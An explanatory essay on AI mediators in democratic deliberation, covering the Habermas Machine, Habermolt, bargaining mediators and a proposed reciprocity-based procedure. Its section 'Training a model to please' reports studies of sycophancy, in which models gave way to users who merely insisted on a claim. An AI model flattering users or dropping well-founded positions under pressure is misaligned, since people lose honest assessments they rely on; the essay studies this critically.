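Only about a thousand people gave their views at Oregon's community meetings. An *AI mediator* could consult far more people at much lower cost. It is an AI system that takes several people's views and drafts statements or proposals for them to accept, criticise or reject. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on it with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

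### How the Habermas Machine works

A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately writes a short opinion, and most include their reasons. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, then drafts sixteen candidate statements meant to express the group's shared views.

A second, smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, uses what each person wrote to predict how that person would rank the sixteen drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze voting method and keeps the winning draft. It repeats the process to get several statements to show the group.

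The participants then rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement. The machine drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the participants rank those too. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about fifteen minutes.

The Schulze method starts by comparing statements two at a time. Suppose the town that wanted to close a shopping street on Saturdays consulted a parent, the baker and a resident without children, and the machine drafted only three statements:

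- **Close:** Close the street every Saturday, because safe play matters more than a modest loss of trade.
- **Trial:** Close it one Saturday a month and see what happens to trade.
- **Open:** Keep it open, because nobody should pay for a public amenity out of their own takings.

The second model predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Close | Trial | Open |
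| Baker | Open | Trial | Close |
| Resident | Trial | Close | Open |

The baker and the resident prefer Trial to Close, and the parent and the resident prefer Trial to Open. Trial therefore wins both comparisons by 2 to 1 and becomes the group's statement, although only one person ranked it first.

The method needs a further step when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose seven people prefer A to B by 5 to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. The method then compares chains of wins, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest win. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because A's direct win over B has a strength of 5, while the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 4. A therefore wins. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote,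 which is useful here because a language model can easily draft the same idea several times.

### What the experiments found

The researchers collected their data in 2023 using a language model from 2022, so the results are a poor guide to how well a mediator built today would write. They are better evidence of how this kind of procedure affects a group.

In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, who received some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and the experiment left out the critique round, so it compared only first drafts. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in whether the statements summarised the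 opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Critiques improved the statements. People preferred the revised version to the first winner about two-thirds of the time. They might simply like whatever comes later, so another experiment included some new drafts that ignored the critiques. Groups ranked the drafts that used the critiques higher.

People's own positions also moved closer together. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. No such change occurred in a comparison experiment where people only read and rated one another's opinions. Groups also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good joint statement may matter more than who writes it. But participants reported no change in their view in 60 percent of rounds, and when support shifted, it moved towards the majority more often than towards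 the minority.

The researchers tested whether the machine neglected minorities by placing each opinion and statement on a line between agreement and disagreement. Minorities made up 29 percent of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is encouraging, but the test measures only where a statement stands between yes and no, not whether it answers the minority's reasons. If the town closed the street once a month instead of every Saturday, it would move towards the baker's position without addressing her complaint that she should not have to pay for other people's amenity.

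Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, which most citizens' assemblies provide, so the new opinions may have been no better informed than the old ones.

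### Does predicted approval make a reason acceptable?

The machine's training takes some account of the quality of arguments. The researchers asked participants to rate each statement's argument, whatever they thought of its conclusion, and used these ratings to train both models. But a well-made argument can still rest on a principle that the people it binds could not accept as fair. The machine chooses among its drafts based on how highly each person is likely to rank them.

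Suppose the baker and the resident both want to keep the street open because most of the children who would play there are immigrants. If the machine drafts a polite statement of this view and both of them rank it first, it wins by 2 to 1. The procedure doesn't require anyone to ask whether the immigrant families could accept the reason. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that harmful or ill-informed opinions can produce a harmful or ill-informed statement. They reduced the risk by removing questions likely to provoke offensive comments, but a town council has to decide some questions that bring out prejudice.

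Unanimous approval would be better evidence, but still not enough. The families might not belong to the group, or they might approve because they expect nothing better, like the immigrants in Gutmann and Thompson's imagined case who consent to being refused treatment. The machine also doesn't check whether a statement would violate someone's basic liberty or deny them basic opportunity.

It satisfies the principle of publicity only in part. Everyone in the group can read the statement, and it is usually clear. But participants write in private and never address one another, so the baker can criticise the statement but cannot ask the parent why her loss counts as modest. People may be franker in private because nobody can disapprove of them, much as Madison thought delegates were more willing to change their minds behind closed doors. A council could keep this frankness and still make people's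 reasons public by publishing the opinions afterwards without names.

Accountability has to come from whoever uses the machine. A participant who thinks the statement misrepresents her can say so in her critique, but no one has to reply. People outside the group have no part in the procedure, even if a decision would affect them. Tessler and colleagues say that anyone using the machine in practice should choose participants carefully and make it part of a larger deliberative process. That is sensible, but the council would still have to answer to the people outside the group.

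The critique round makes the first statement provisional for a few minutes. The procedure ends after the final choice, so a participant who finds new evidence the following week cannot reopen it. This matters little if the statement only contributes to debate. If the council adopts the statement as policy, the council will have to provide the appeals and reviews that the machine lacks.

### Is agreement the right goal?

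The *Noema* article *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the Habermas Machine's designers treated convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked, and so settled in advance whether democracy should aim at consensus. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, the philosopher Alessandro Volpe raises related doubts about what kind of agreement the machine produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it assumes. According to Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus, so the machine may not suit its name.

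The objection is stronger on Gutmann and Thompson's view, because they test the reasons for a law and do not require agreement on the law itself. Citizens who argue about abortion in good faith may come to better understand why they disagree and to respect one another more. Gutmann and Thompson would call that a success, but it might look like a failure on the machine's main measures, which are approval of the statement and agreement within the group.

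Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine keeps participation private and reduces people's part in deliberation to writing and rating opinions. He also points out that a language model generated the questions, which gave the system some control over the agenda. This matters less than it seems, because the researchers wrote the model's examples and reviewed its results, and a council would presumably bring its own question. He is right about what participants do. They also write critiques, but they never have to answer another person's objection, and answering objections is a large part of what Gutmann and Thompson mean by deliberation.

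The designers have since replied to some of these worries. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues say the original design "bracketed" the quality of people's contributions to concentrate on combining them fairly. They would now consider adding expert information and AI assistants that help people check facts or express their views. They also suggest showing people the rankings the machine predicts for them, so they can correct mistakes.

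They deny that common ground has to mean a shared conclusion. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and they cite Gutmann and Thompson's economy of moral disagreement to support this. They also describe the machine's statements as proposals that people are free to reject. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) take a similar view in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, comparing the output of such systems to a compass that helps a public find its way and warning against using it to make binding decisions.

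This is a good answer to the charge that an AI mediator must hide disagreement. The machine tested could draft a statement such as "we agree on this but not on that". But the statement would win only if people were likely to rank it above a more agreeable-sounding one, and nothing in the design favors it for being candid.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge several open problems. The second model may be less accurate about people who do not write standard English. Participants may misstate their opinions to steer the result, and nobody knows whether they would argue in good faith if a real decision depended on it. The designers also worry that large groups could end up with "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They suggest dividing a thousand people into a hundred tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the results in stages, which would be easier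 for participants to check. But if one person at every table had the same unusual objection, it could disappear from all hundred statements before the second stage.

### Training a model to please

Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing answers of that kind. People tend to like being agreed with. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that models trained this way learn to smooth over disagreement. A model may express a wide range of views across its users and still tell each of them that they are right.

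Researchers tested two models on conversations in which a user made a claim about a contested matter and then insisted on it without giving any new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user in 73 percent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81 percent of 100. When the models changed position, annotators judged that they had a good reason in only 18 and 11 percent of cases, respectively. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves and told annotators to count unclear cases as giving in, which may exaggerate the problem. Newer models have since replaced both.

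Unlike a personal assistant, a mediator cannot simply agree with five people who disagree with one another, but it can look for words that each of them will read as agreement. In the Saturday street dispute, it could write that the town should balance children's safety with the needs of local business. The parent, the baker and the resident might all rank this statement first, but it would give none of them a reason to accept the others' position, and the council would still have to decide whether to close the street.

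### Learning rules from people's reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) makes more direct use of reasons. It proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, a method for writing a *constitution*, meaning a list of principles that developers use to train a language model. The method has to combine many people's views into rules that affect all of them, although it does not mediate a particular dispute.

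An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, infers principles only from people's choices between pairs of answers, but one choice can have many explanations. Bell and colleagues give an example in which a user types "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and the model has to ask what this means. An annotator preferred the longer of two replies. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people want more detail, but the annotator explained that the shorter reply sounded snarky and dismissive.

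Grounded Constitutional AI uses people's explanations for their choices as well as the choices themselves. A language model rewrites each explanation as a general principle. The system then groups similar principles, summarises each group, and keeps the summaries that best predict which answers people chose. It also draws principles from a separate survey that asked people what values AI should follow, favouring those on which people's statements are most alike.

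This is closer to deliberation than a method that uses choices alone, because it is designed to find out what people meant. But the system still selects principles by how well they predict preferences or how closely people's statements match. Either test could favor a widely shared bad reason over an unusual but excellent one.

The researchers asked a question close to the reciprocity test, but only after the system had written the constitution. They showed 51 people one constitution from each method and asked, among other things, which one a pluralistic community could reasonably accept. The grounded version won 25 to 10, with 16 ties. Forty-one of the 51 preferred it for their own use. It also won 43 to 2 on moral grounding, with six ties, which the researchers exclude when they report a 96 percent win rate.

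These results do not show that collecting reasons made the difference, because the grounded constitution also drew on the separate survey, in which people talked much more about safety and fairness. When participants explained their choices, all 70 answers that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness favoured the grounded version. Fifty other people who rated the principles one at a time found little difference between the two methods and rated the older method's principles slightly fairer. Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that people should discuss and ratify, but their method does not include a way to do this.

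### Sending an AI to deliberate

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built Habermolt, a public website that relieves people of even more work, and studied it in *HABERMOLT*. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them, keeps notes on their views and then joins deliberations on their behalf, often without consulting them again. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank them, and the Schulze method picks the winning statement. By late May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations and its agents had written 2,404 opinions.

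Of the existing systems, this one has the most provisional design. Deliberations stay open unless their creator closes them. Users can edit their agent's notes, opinions, rankings and statements at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user something their agent recently did and invites them to correct it. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by the site, only eight had revised one.

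Some of the others may have been satisfied, but there is reason to doubt that the agents represented them well. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, although the researchers had only 33 interview-based opinions. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". They seem to have been giving the language model's usual view of the subject rather than the reasons of 36 different people. Correcting the notes improves what an agent writes in future but doesn't change its past opinions, so an active agent can spread a mistake through many deliberations.

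The site's current winner can also depend on judgments nobody has made. When someone adds a statement, the site puts it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders. This keeps the result up to date, but Gutmann and Thompson want losers to have a chance to persuade people. A user who never reads the other side's reasons cannot be persuaded by them, even if her agent has read them all.

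Low and colleagues also found evidence of a trade-off between approval and substance when they compared ten ways of producing a joint statement, using other language models as judges. Habermolt's own method produced the statements that best matched the agents' views. A single model told to be specific produced the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on, but these matched the agents' views less well. People can more easily find something to reject in a statement that says who must do what by when.

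### Mediators that find a bargain

Some AI mediators do not try to produce shared reasons. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, had people play a seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. The buyer wanted a refund and said the seller had sent the wrong jersey. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. The researchers assigned each of the 164 sellers to an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or no mediator.

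The mediators could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology, so they could look for *joint gains*, deals that leave both sides better off because each gives up something it values less. For example, if the buyer cares most about the money and the seller about the bad review, the seller can pay the refund and the buyer can take the review down. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators.

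Sellers expressed less anger and other negative emotion after the AI mediator spoke. The mediator also seemed to help the two sides achieve larger joint gains when their priorities differed most, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. Forty-seven percent of disputes with the AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent with none, but these differences could easily be due to chance. The human mediators were untrained, and professionals might have done much better.

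Neither side has to justify its position to reach a good trade-off. The buyer and seller can settle without agreeing on whether the listing was misleading. Gutmann and Thompson do not object to this in itself, since they allow bargaining when it can be justified to the people it affects. Two people arguing over a jersey can usually be left to decide what a refund is worth to them. But if the listing was misleading and the buyer removes an honest review in exchange for the money, the next customer loses the warning, and the mediator had no instructions to consider that customer.

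## How could an AI mediator apply reciprocity and provisionality?

The AI mediator in the jersey dispute looked for a trade that both sides would accept. A mediator that followed Gutmann and Thompson's principles would also have to examine people's reasons, consider people outside the dispute, and leave the result open to challenge. Gutmann and Thompson never described such a system. The procedure below is based on their principles, and nobody has tested it.

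### A procedure

1. **Separate the preference from the reason.** The mediator records what each person wants and, separately, why other people should have to go along with it. If someone gives no reason, it asks for one.
2. **Check the reason.** The mediator applies the steps of the reciprocity test and names the step, if any, at which the reason seems to fail.
3. **Ask for a restatement.** The mediator tells the speaker which step caused the trouble and asks a question that might help. It does not delete the original reason or write a new one. A speaker who thinks the verdict is wrong can take it to a human official.
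4. **Draft a proposal.** Using the reasons that passed, the mediator looks for the proposal that rejects as little as possible of the remaining positions.
5. **Publish the reasons and the dissent.** Anyone the decision would affect can read the reasons on each side, without names, and the objections that the proposal leaves unanswered.
6. **Set a review date and grounds for appeal.** The officials who adopt the proposal announce when they will reconsider it, what evidence would make them do so sooner, and who may ask them to.

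A council, not the mediator, decides whether to adopt, change or reject the proposal, and it answers to residents for what it does. The fourth step applies the economy of moral disagreement to the policy as well as to the arguments for it. A councillor who agrees with May could keep her own policy and use the mediator's work only to justify it more considerately.

Zaghouani has proposed a mediator with some similar features. It would link each clause of a draft to the contributions behind it, and test each link by removing a contribution and generating the clause again. If the clause comes out the same, that contribution probably had little influence on it. Each draft would also need a line naming the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. Participants could challenge three clauses per round that they think misrepresent them, or more if their views are less common. Zaghouani's sample formula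 would give someone whose group makes up a tenth of the participants 3 + 2 × (1 − 0.1), or 4.8 challenges, presumably rounded to five.

### Women-only hours at a swimming pool

An invented town has one public pool, open 80 hours a week. Some residents ask the council for women-only hours, and six people send the mediator their views.

| Claim | Verdict | Restated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Religious command: there must be women-only hours because God forbids women to swim in front of men. | Fails on accessibility | I pay for the pool like everyone else, but my conscience keeps me out of it at every hour it is open. |
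| Privacy: I have scars from surgery and cannot face swimming while men are there. | Passes | None needed |
| Equal access: men pay for the pool too, so the council should not shut them out because of their sex. | Passes | None needed |
| Cost: paying extra lifeguards would leave less money for children's lessons. | Passes, if anyone can check the figures | None needed |
| Hostility to a minority: the women who want this do not belong here and should get nothing. | Fails on principle | Separate sessions will divide the town. |
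| Convenience: I like to swim on Tuesday evenings. | Fails as a moral reason | People who work all day can swim only in the evening, so the council should not close many evenings to them. |

The religious woman's restated reason resembles the argument Galston made for the parents in *Mozert*. Like the man's objection, it appeals to equal access. Both reasons pass, so the mediator cannot settle the dispute by rejecting one of them.

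The hostile resident may not believe his second argument. But Gutmann and Thompson do not judge motives, and his argument at least includes a prediction that other people can check, for instance by seeing whether women who start in the separate sessions later join mixed lessons. If he had refused to restate his reason, the council could not have cited that reason for its decision.

The privacy claim is also about the speaker's own interests, so a crude classifier might reject it along with the Tuesday swimmer's. It passes because it appeals to a good that everyone needs and that basic liberty protects. But a regular evening swim may also matter a lot to a person's health, so the boundary between the two claims isn't sharp.

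The mediator then drafts a proposal for the pool to hold women-only sessions for six months, on Wednesdays from 1 to 3 p.m. and Sundays from 6 to 8 p.m. These sessions take up 4 of the 80 hours and leave every weekday evening mixed. Lifeguards already on the rota will cover them to keep costs down. If thirty men ask for a men-only session, the council will offer one on the same terms. The published dissent will record that some residents think a public pool should never exclude anyone because of sex, even briefly, and that the proposal does not satisfy them.

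About 20 people used to attend each mixed session at those times, and men made about 1,000 visits a week to the pool as a whole. The council announces that any of the following figures, averaged over eight weeks, will trigger an early review.

| Measure | Trigger | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance at women-only sessions | Below 10 | The sessions may cost other swimmers more than they are worth. |
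| Attendance at women-only sessions | Above 40, in a pool that holds 50 | Two sessions may be too few. |
| Share of those attending who had not used the pool in the past year | Below 25 percent | Most of the women could already use the pool. |
| Men's visits to the whole pool | Below 950 a week | Men may not be able to switch to other hours. |

Men may also swim less in winter, so the council should compare the last figure with the same weeks of the previous year. A trigger only reopens the question. If eight women come to each session and none of them could swim otherwise, the council may decide to keep the sessions, because a claim to privacy doesn't get weaker when few people share it.

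The six residents include neither a mother who swims with her nine-year-old son nor a trans woman who wants to know whether she may attend. The wording of the rule matters to both, so either could appeal on the ground that the process left out someone affected. The council would then have to answer a question that the six never raised.

### Can a model classify reasons reliably?

Political scientists were scoring arguments long before language models could. Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index in 2003 to measure how well parliamentary debates met standards drawn from Habermas. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) lists the index's seven categories: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect for the groups a policy would help, respect for other people's demands, respect for counterarguments, and constructive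 politics, which means looking for common ground. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025) describes newer measures, including one that scores online comments on twenty dimensions.

A coder gives a speech 0 for justification if the speaker makes a demand without a reason, 1 if the speaker gives a reason but doesn't completely link it to the demand, 2 if the link is complete, and 3 if there are two complete justifications. For respect towards a group, explicitly negative remarks score 0, neutral ones 1 and positive ones 2.

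This index measures how fully and courteously people argue, but not whether the people bound by a law could accept the principle behind it, so a reason can score high and still fail the reciprocity test. For example, a polite segregationist who offers two complete arguments would get 3 for justification and 1 for respect. Researchers have tested language models with this index more than with any measure closer to the reciprocity test, so the results are a useful guide to the easier parts of the mediator's job.

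In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues used Google's Gemma 4 model to score each message in 391 online discussions about US policies. They compared all of its scores with those from a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some with the consensus of three human raters. In the table, a correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

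| Category | Gemma and humans: same score | Correlation | Gemma and Gemini: same score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 60.7% | 0.74 | 76.2% | 0.82 |
| Content of justification | 70.8% | 0.31 | 83.5% | 0.42 |
| Respect for groups | 73.0% | 0.05 | 92.6% | 0.32 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 42.7% | 0.49 | 79.4% | 0.77 |

Gemma was fairly good at telling a well-justified message from a poorly justified one. Its scores for respect towards groups often matched the human scores, but mostly because nearly every message got the same score. When the scores varied, Gemma's had almost no relation to the humans'. This is worrying because, of all the categories, this one comes closest to measuring hostility towards a minority. The human comparison covered only 89 relevant messages, and few of them can have been openly hostile, so a council can't tell from it whether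 the model would catch real contempt.

Shizgal and colleagues had six models score 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. They measured how well the models agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually call a result reliable at 0.80 or above and tentative from 0.67, according to *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026). The original index averaged only 0.40, and its category for level of justification got 0.08. The category "respect and civility" did much better, at 0.79, but it came from a different set of criteria, which a model had written after reading academic work on deliberation.

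These models agreed on whether a meeting was civil but hardly at all on how well people had justified their demands, and a mediator needs the second judgment more. Part of the difficulty is probably the length of the excerpts, which ran to as many as 1,500 words. Half of the speakers' turns were ten words or shorter, so each score covered many people. Gemma and Gemini agreed much better on justification when they scored single messages. Shizgal and colleagues also cite 2025 work in which Mitchell Bosley gave a model a few worked examples of the index and achieved agreement comparable to that of human coders. A mediator should therefore check one claim at a time and work from examples.

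Agreement between classifiers can also mislead. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) describes an independent expert who compared classifications without knowing whether a human or a model had made them. The expert sometimes preferred the model's reading to one the human coders shared, and sometimes rejected both when the humans and the model moderately agreed. So if the mediator disagrees with a council clerk about the religious woman's claim, someone has to re-examine the claim before deciding which of them is wrong.

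### The arithmetic of error

Suppose a city collects 10,000 claims, and 2 percent of them fail the test because they rest on hostility to some group. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 percent of the failing claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that fail | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Claims that pass | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

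Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27 percent, are correct. The detector classifies 94.9 percent of the claims correctly, but a detector that never flagged anything would classify 98 percent correctly. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.39 here, which reflects the problem better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports the same pattern among human coders. For four sets of texts in which fewer than 14 percent of labels were positive, coders agreed more than 85 percent of the time, but alpha stayed below 0.45.

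If the city deleted every flagged claim, it would silence 490 people with acceptable reasons to remove 180 hostile claims. Under the procedure above, those 490 people are instead asked unnecessarily to restate their reasons, which takes each of them a few minutes. The 20 hostile claims that the detector misses go into the published record, where residents and officials can still object to them. This is a strong argument for asking people to restate their reasons instead of deleting their claims.

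The result depends heavily on how common failing claims are. If half of the 10,000 claims failed, perhaps because people had stated only their own convenience, the same detector would make 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so 95 percent of its flags would be right. A city could then trust the mediator's flags for missing reasons far more than its flags for prejudice.

Even a few minutes' inconvenience can be unfair if it keeps falling on the same people. If half of the wrong flags went to members of a religion that made up a tenth of the city, they would learn that the mediator treats them with suspicion. The city should check a random sample of flagged and unflagged claims by hand and publish the error rates for each group.

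### Predicted agreement is not justification

A mediator has to estimate which reasons and proposals people could accept. Gutmann and Thompson do not accept a philosopher's estimate as a substitute for actual deliberation, and a model's prediction seems no better. This worry applies to the Habermas Machine, because Tessler and colleagues report that the vote it simulates from predicted rankings did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that people liked.

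The best reply is that a prediction can help people deliberate without replacing their deliberation. If the model predicts that shift workers will object to the Sunday session, the council has a reason to ask them and can then answer what they actually say. Not every resident has to take part, since Gutmann and Thompson allow accountable representatives to deliberate for other citizens.

This reply fails if the only reason the council gives residents is the model's prediction that 82 percent of them would accept the proposal. That reason is merely procedural, and it is weak because nobody has voted. Officials who are short of time will be tempted to use it anyway. This would be harder if they had to publish at least one real person's reply to each main reason before voting.

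### Restating a reason can change it

The religious woman wants to obey God, but her restated reason is about paying for a pool she cannot use. If the record contains only the restated reason, the council may think a refund would satisfy her. Stanley Fish would add that she has been allowed to speak only after agreeing to argue in liberal terms.

The mediator can avoid the first problem by keeping both statements. Her faith explains why mixed swimming is impossible for her, and her argument about access explains why other people should accommodate her. A council that reads both will understand that a refund or a screen across half the pool would not help. Rawls's proviso would also permit including both.

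Asking a question is also less intrusive than writing her argument for her. In a study of 1,173 Americans, Li and colleagues tested a chatbot designed to ask questions. Before discussing a policy in groups of three, some participants spent seven minutes with the chatbot, which asked what they believed, what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions on their own or watched an unrelated video. The groups that had used the chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the Discourse Quality Index. After a question about health, one participant who thought people on Medicaid should have to work concluded that the logic was "somewhat circular", since people need to be healthy before they can work.

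Most participants thought the chatbot was neutral and felt in control of the conversation. The improvement appeared only in groups whose members disagreed, which is where a mediator would work. But the same model both ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may have been biased towards the kind of argument the chatbot encouraged. The questions also affected people's opinions. Those who used the chatbot tended to change their minds while reflecting, before hearing from anyone in their group, whereas the other participants changed theirs during the discussion.

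Even a neutral-sounding question can change what someone thinks, so the mediator should let the woman approve or withdraw her restated reason. Fish's objection still partly holds, because the woman has to supply a second argument and the man who wants equal access does not. The mediator reduces that burden by helping her find the argument.

### Whose idea of "reasonable"?

A model learns what counts as a reasonable argument from the text its developers chose and the answers they rewarded. Vishwarupe and colleagues raise this problem about their own method for judging whether a chatbot changes its position on principle, since someone has to write the scoring rules and people disagree about what "principled" means.

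In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) had 605 people in the United States and Latin America discuss subjects such as abortion with a version of Meta's Llama model. In one condition the model presented views from different groups in a country, and in another it stubbornly defended a single position. Talking to the balanced version was indirectly associated with greater empathy for other cultures among the Americans but not among the Latin Americans. The Latin Americans more often felt that the model lacked knowledge of their culture, even though it wrote in Spanish or Portuguese.

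The study measured how people felt about the chatbot, not how well it classified their reasons, and newer models may know more about Brazil. But a model that writes in the style of an exam answer may also give higher scores to people who argue in that style. A woman who explains her claim by telling the story of her first day at the pool could score lower for justification than a neighbour who lists two premises and a conclusion.

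Human officials also learned their idea of what is reasonable, and nobody can easily inspect it. A council can test an AI mediator in ways that it cannot test a clerk. It can submit the same claim a hundred times, changing only the speaker's religion or dialect, and count how often the verdict changes. It can publish the mediator's instructions and let residents suggest examples that the model handles badly. It can also compare several models, although they may share a bias if their developers trained them on much the same text.

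This reply is persuasive for one town that carries out the tests. The danger is greater if a thousand towns buy the same mediator, because a bias in the model could exclude the same argument in all of them, whereas a prejudiced clerk affects only the people who come to one desk.

### The mediator's own rules

To learn why the mediator rejected their reasons, residents will sometimes need to look beyond the council's instructions to the rules that the model's developer gave it. Two leading developers publish such rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses it to train them. It replaced a list of separate principles with explanations, but kept firm rules for some very high-stakes cases. Under the constitution, Claude should, where feasible, act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept, which is close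 to the reciprocity test.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI said it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. It is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

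Both companies therefore give reasons for their rules, publish them and revise them. This satisfies much of the principle of publicity, and Anthropic also lets anyone reuse its text for free. But according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*, the company wrote the document primarily for Claude. Although the swimmers can read its reasons, Gutmann and Thompson think the people a decision binds are owed reasons addressed to them.

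Few people outside the companies have any regular way to change these documents. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution, which also lists "several Claude models" as authors. The Decoder reports that the company also consulted outside experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology. The experts could comment before publication, but nobody elected them and they do not answer to the residents of any town. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public proposed principles for a model and voted on them. OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people in 2025 and changed some of its rules in response.

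These consultations are worthwhile, but the companies chose when to hold them and what to do with the answers. Neither company appears to offer outsiders anything like the right of appeal that NICE gives drug companies and patient groups. Both documents are morally provisional in Gutmann and Thompson's terms, because Anthropic and OpenAI revise them in response to arguments, but they are hardly politically provisional, because the people they affect cannot change them through their own deliberation.

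A company could reply that its rules are not laws and that dissatisfied customers can go elsewhere. This is a good answer to someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday, but not to the swimmer, because the council chose the mediator and she would have to move to another town to use a different one.

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that such people are owed a justification. They think two common goals for AI, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when an AI system deals with several parties. They also think neither goal adequately addresses the need to justify the system's behaviour to everyone it affects. They would align AI with principles reached through a fair process.

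The swimming pool illustrates their first criticism. A mediator that tried to be faithful to human intent would have to decide whether to follow the council that pays for it, the woman who wants separate hours or the man who objects to them. OpenAI could answer that its other values, such as honesty and human agency, also guide the model. But each party could appeal to its own agency, so the mediator would still need a principle for choosing between them.

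Gabriel and Keeling's alternative is closer to Gutmann and Thompson's view, but it depends on what makes a process fair. A process that looks fair can still produce a principle that violates someone's basic liberty, so Gutmann and Thompson would also limit the content of the principles. People would also disagree about the design of the process, so its designers would owe them reasons for the design too.

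Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that unelected people, such as public health officials and car designers, already make many controversial decisions. Others can usually accept these decisions because democratic institutions indirectly oversee the people who make them, and because those people can give reasonable justifications that others may contest. Schuster and Kilov make the more modest proposal that AI should meet the same two conditions, and they are less hopeful about involving the public in its training.

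A council could do some of this through its contract with the mediator's supplier. It could require notice before the supplier changes the model, rerun its test claims after each change, and let residents appeal any verdict to a person who can overrule the mediator. It could also refuse any model whose developer keeps the model's rules secret. A single town has little power to make a developer change those rules, so residents who object to them would need help from a legislature that can require the developer to answer.
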